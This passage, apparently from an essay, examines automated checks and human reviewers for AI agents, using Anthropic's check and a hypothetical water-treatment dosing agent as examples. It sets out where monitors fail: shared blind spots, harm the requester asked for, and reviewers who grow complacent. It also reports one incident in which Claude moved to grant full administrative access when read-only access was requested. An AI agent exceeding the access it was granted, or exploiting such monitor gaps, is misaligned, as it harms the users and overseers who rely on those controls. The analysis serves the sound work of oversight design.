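Anthropic builds both the agent and the check, and it decides what counts as dangerous. It also gains when the check interrupts less. By the company's count, business customers who adopted the check complete about 25% more code changes. A disaster would also hurt Anthropic, so it has reasons to be strict, but a customer can't tell from outside how it has balanced strictness against fewer interruptions.

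A shared blind spot would be harder to notice than a commercial bias. If the water company's vendor wrote a check for its own dosing agent, it might build in the agent's assumption that the tank is always full. The check would then approve the dangerous dose every time. Buying the check from another company would remove the commercial tie but might not remove the shared assumption. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same cases.

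Apollo's work suggests that outsiders can partly remedy this by testing a developer's check on cases the developer never saw, which makes the check more trustworthy. The water company can also add simple limits of its own, such as a minimum dose that rises automatically when the tank level falls. Gusto, a business software company in Vorwerck's article, similarly routes its agents' connections to other systems through a layer that it controls, with narrow permissions.

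It is also difficult to make an automated check independent of the person requesting the action. Anthropic's check tests, among other things, whether an action fits what the user asked for, which helps when an agent goes too far. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped Claude from granting full administrative control. But this test wouldn't catch the reduction in disinfectant, because the operations manager asked for it. Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4% leave out harm that users explicitly requested, so they don't measure how well the check protects other people from the user. Some of the check's rules apply whatever the user wants, such as the one against sending secrets outside the company, but the customer's administrators decide whether to use the check at all.

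### Do people and automated checks miss the same things?

Two safeguards are better than one if each catches what the other misses. In the experiment with paid testers, however, adding the human raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused only 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed, a difference that chance can't easily explain. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so a company can't assume that human reviewers' errors are unrelated to the check's.

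But the testers were approving request after request on a project that wasn't theirs. A qualified reviewer with other sources of information might catch quite different things. The check can compare a command with the user's instruction within seconds, and it would be as thorough on the thousandth command as on the first. The chemist can telephone the treatment works and ask whether the tank is full. Nobody seems to have measured how much such a reviewer adds to an automated check, so the effect on the water company has to be a guess:

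| Safeguard | Harmful changes let through (of 10) | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist who stops 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Check that stops 89% | 1.1 | 31% |
| Both, if the chemist stops 30% of what the check misses | 0.8 | 45% |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 0.2 | 80% |

The 89% comes from computer commands, and a check on chlorine doses might be much better or worse. Still, the table shows why grave actions should have both a human reviewer and an automated check. Neither alone makes a year without harm likely, and the value of using both depends mostly on how different their errors are. Giving the chemist separate sensors may therefore improve safety more than spending the same money on a slightly better check.

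If both are used and the check removes nine in ten harmful proposals first, the chemist will see about one real danger a year and may stop looking for them. Planted test cases would give the chemist some practice at spotting dangers. The chemist should also decide before seeing the check's result, because experts defer to advice like "the system found no problem."

Programmers who use the check already divide the work in roughly this way. Before it existed, an engineer at the self-driving car company Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck about turning the automatic mode off when working on live infrastructure and verifying each step by hand. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, which makes their caution stronger evidence. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes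 changes to live systems themselves, although it has a commercial reason to recommend its check for everything.

But a programmer who follows that advice is still the requester. Someone qualified from outside the project should review changes that could harm strangers, such as changes to a hospital's database.

### Emergencies

Some actions can't wait 30 minutes. If sewage enters the river at three in the morning, a delay may do more harm than a mistake. Let W be the harm from waiting for a review and H the harm from a bad proposal. A review prevents p × s × H of harm on average, where p is the share of proposals that are harmful and s is the stop rate, so skipping it makes sense only if

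W > p × s × H.

At the water company, with p at 2% and s at 80%, the delay would have to do more than 1.6% as much harm as a bad dose. That threshold is low, and many real emergencies would meet it. But p is probably much higher in an emergency, when the river is in conditions the agent has rarely encountered and a sensor may have failed. If 20% of the agent's proposals were harmful then, the threshold would rise to 16%.

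The company can avoid most of these calculations by deciding in advance what may happen without a review. Stopping the agent should never need approval. Bengio and colleagues also describe milder responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it from sensitive systems, and recommend ways to reverse what it has done. The water company's chemists could agree on a few emergency settings on an ordinary weekday, when they have more time and better information than anyone will have at three in the morning. The agent or the night clerk could then switch to one immediately, but anything else would still need a chemist's review.

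An emergency change to the dose should also expire after a few hours unless a chemist confirms it. The dose would then return to its approved setting or another safe one, so nobody could make a change permanent by calling it urgent. Britain applies the same principle to urgent interception warrants, which a judge must review within three working days, but a water supply needs a much shorter limit. Someone outside the operations department should read the record of every emergency, because a manager whose proposals keep getting refused has an incentive to declare one.
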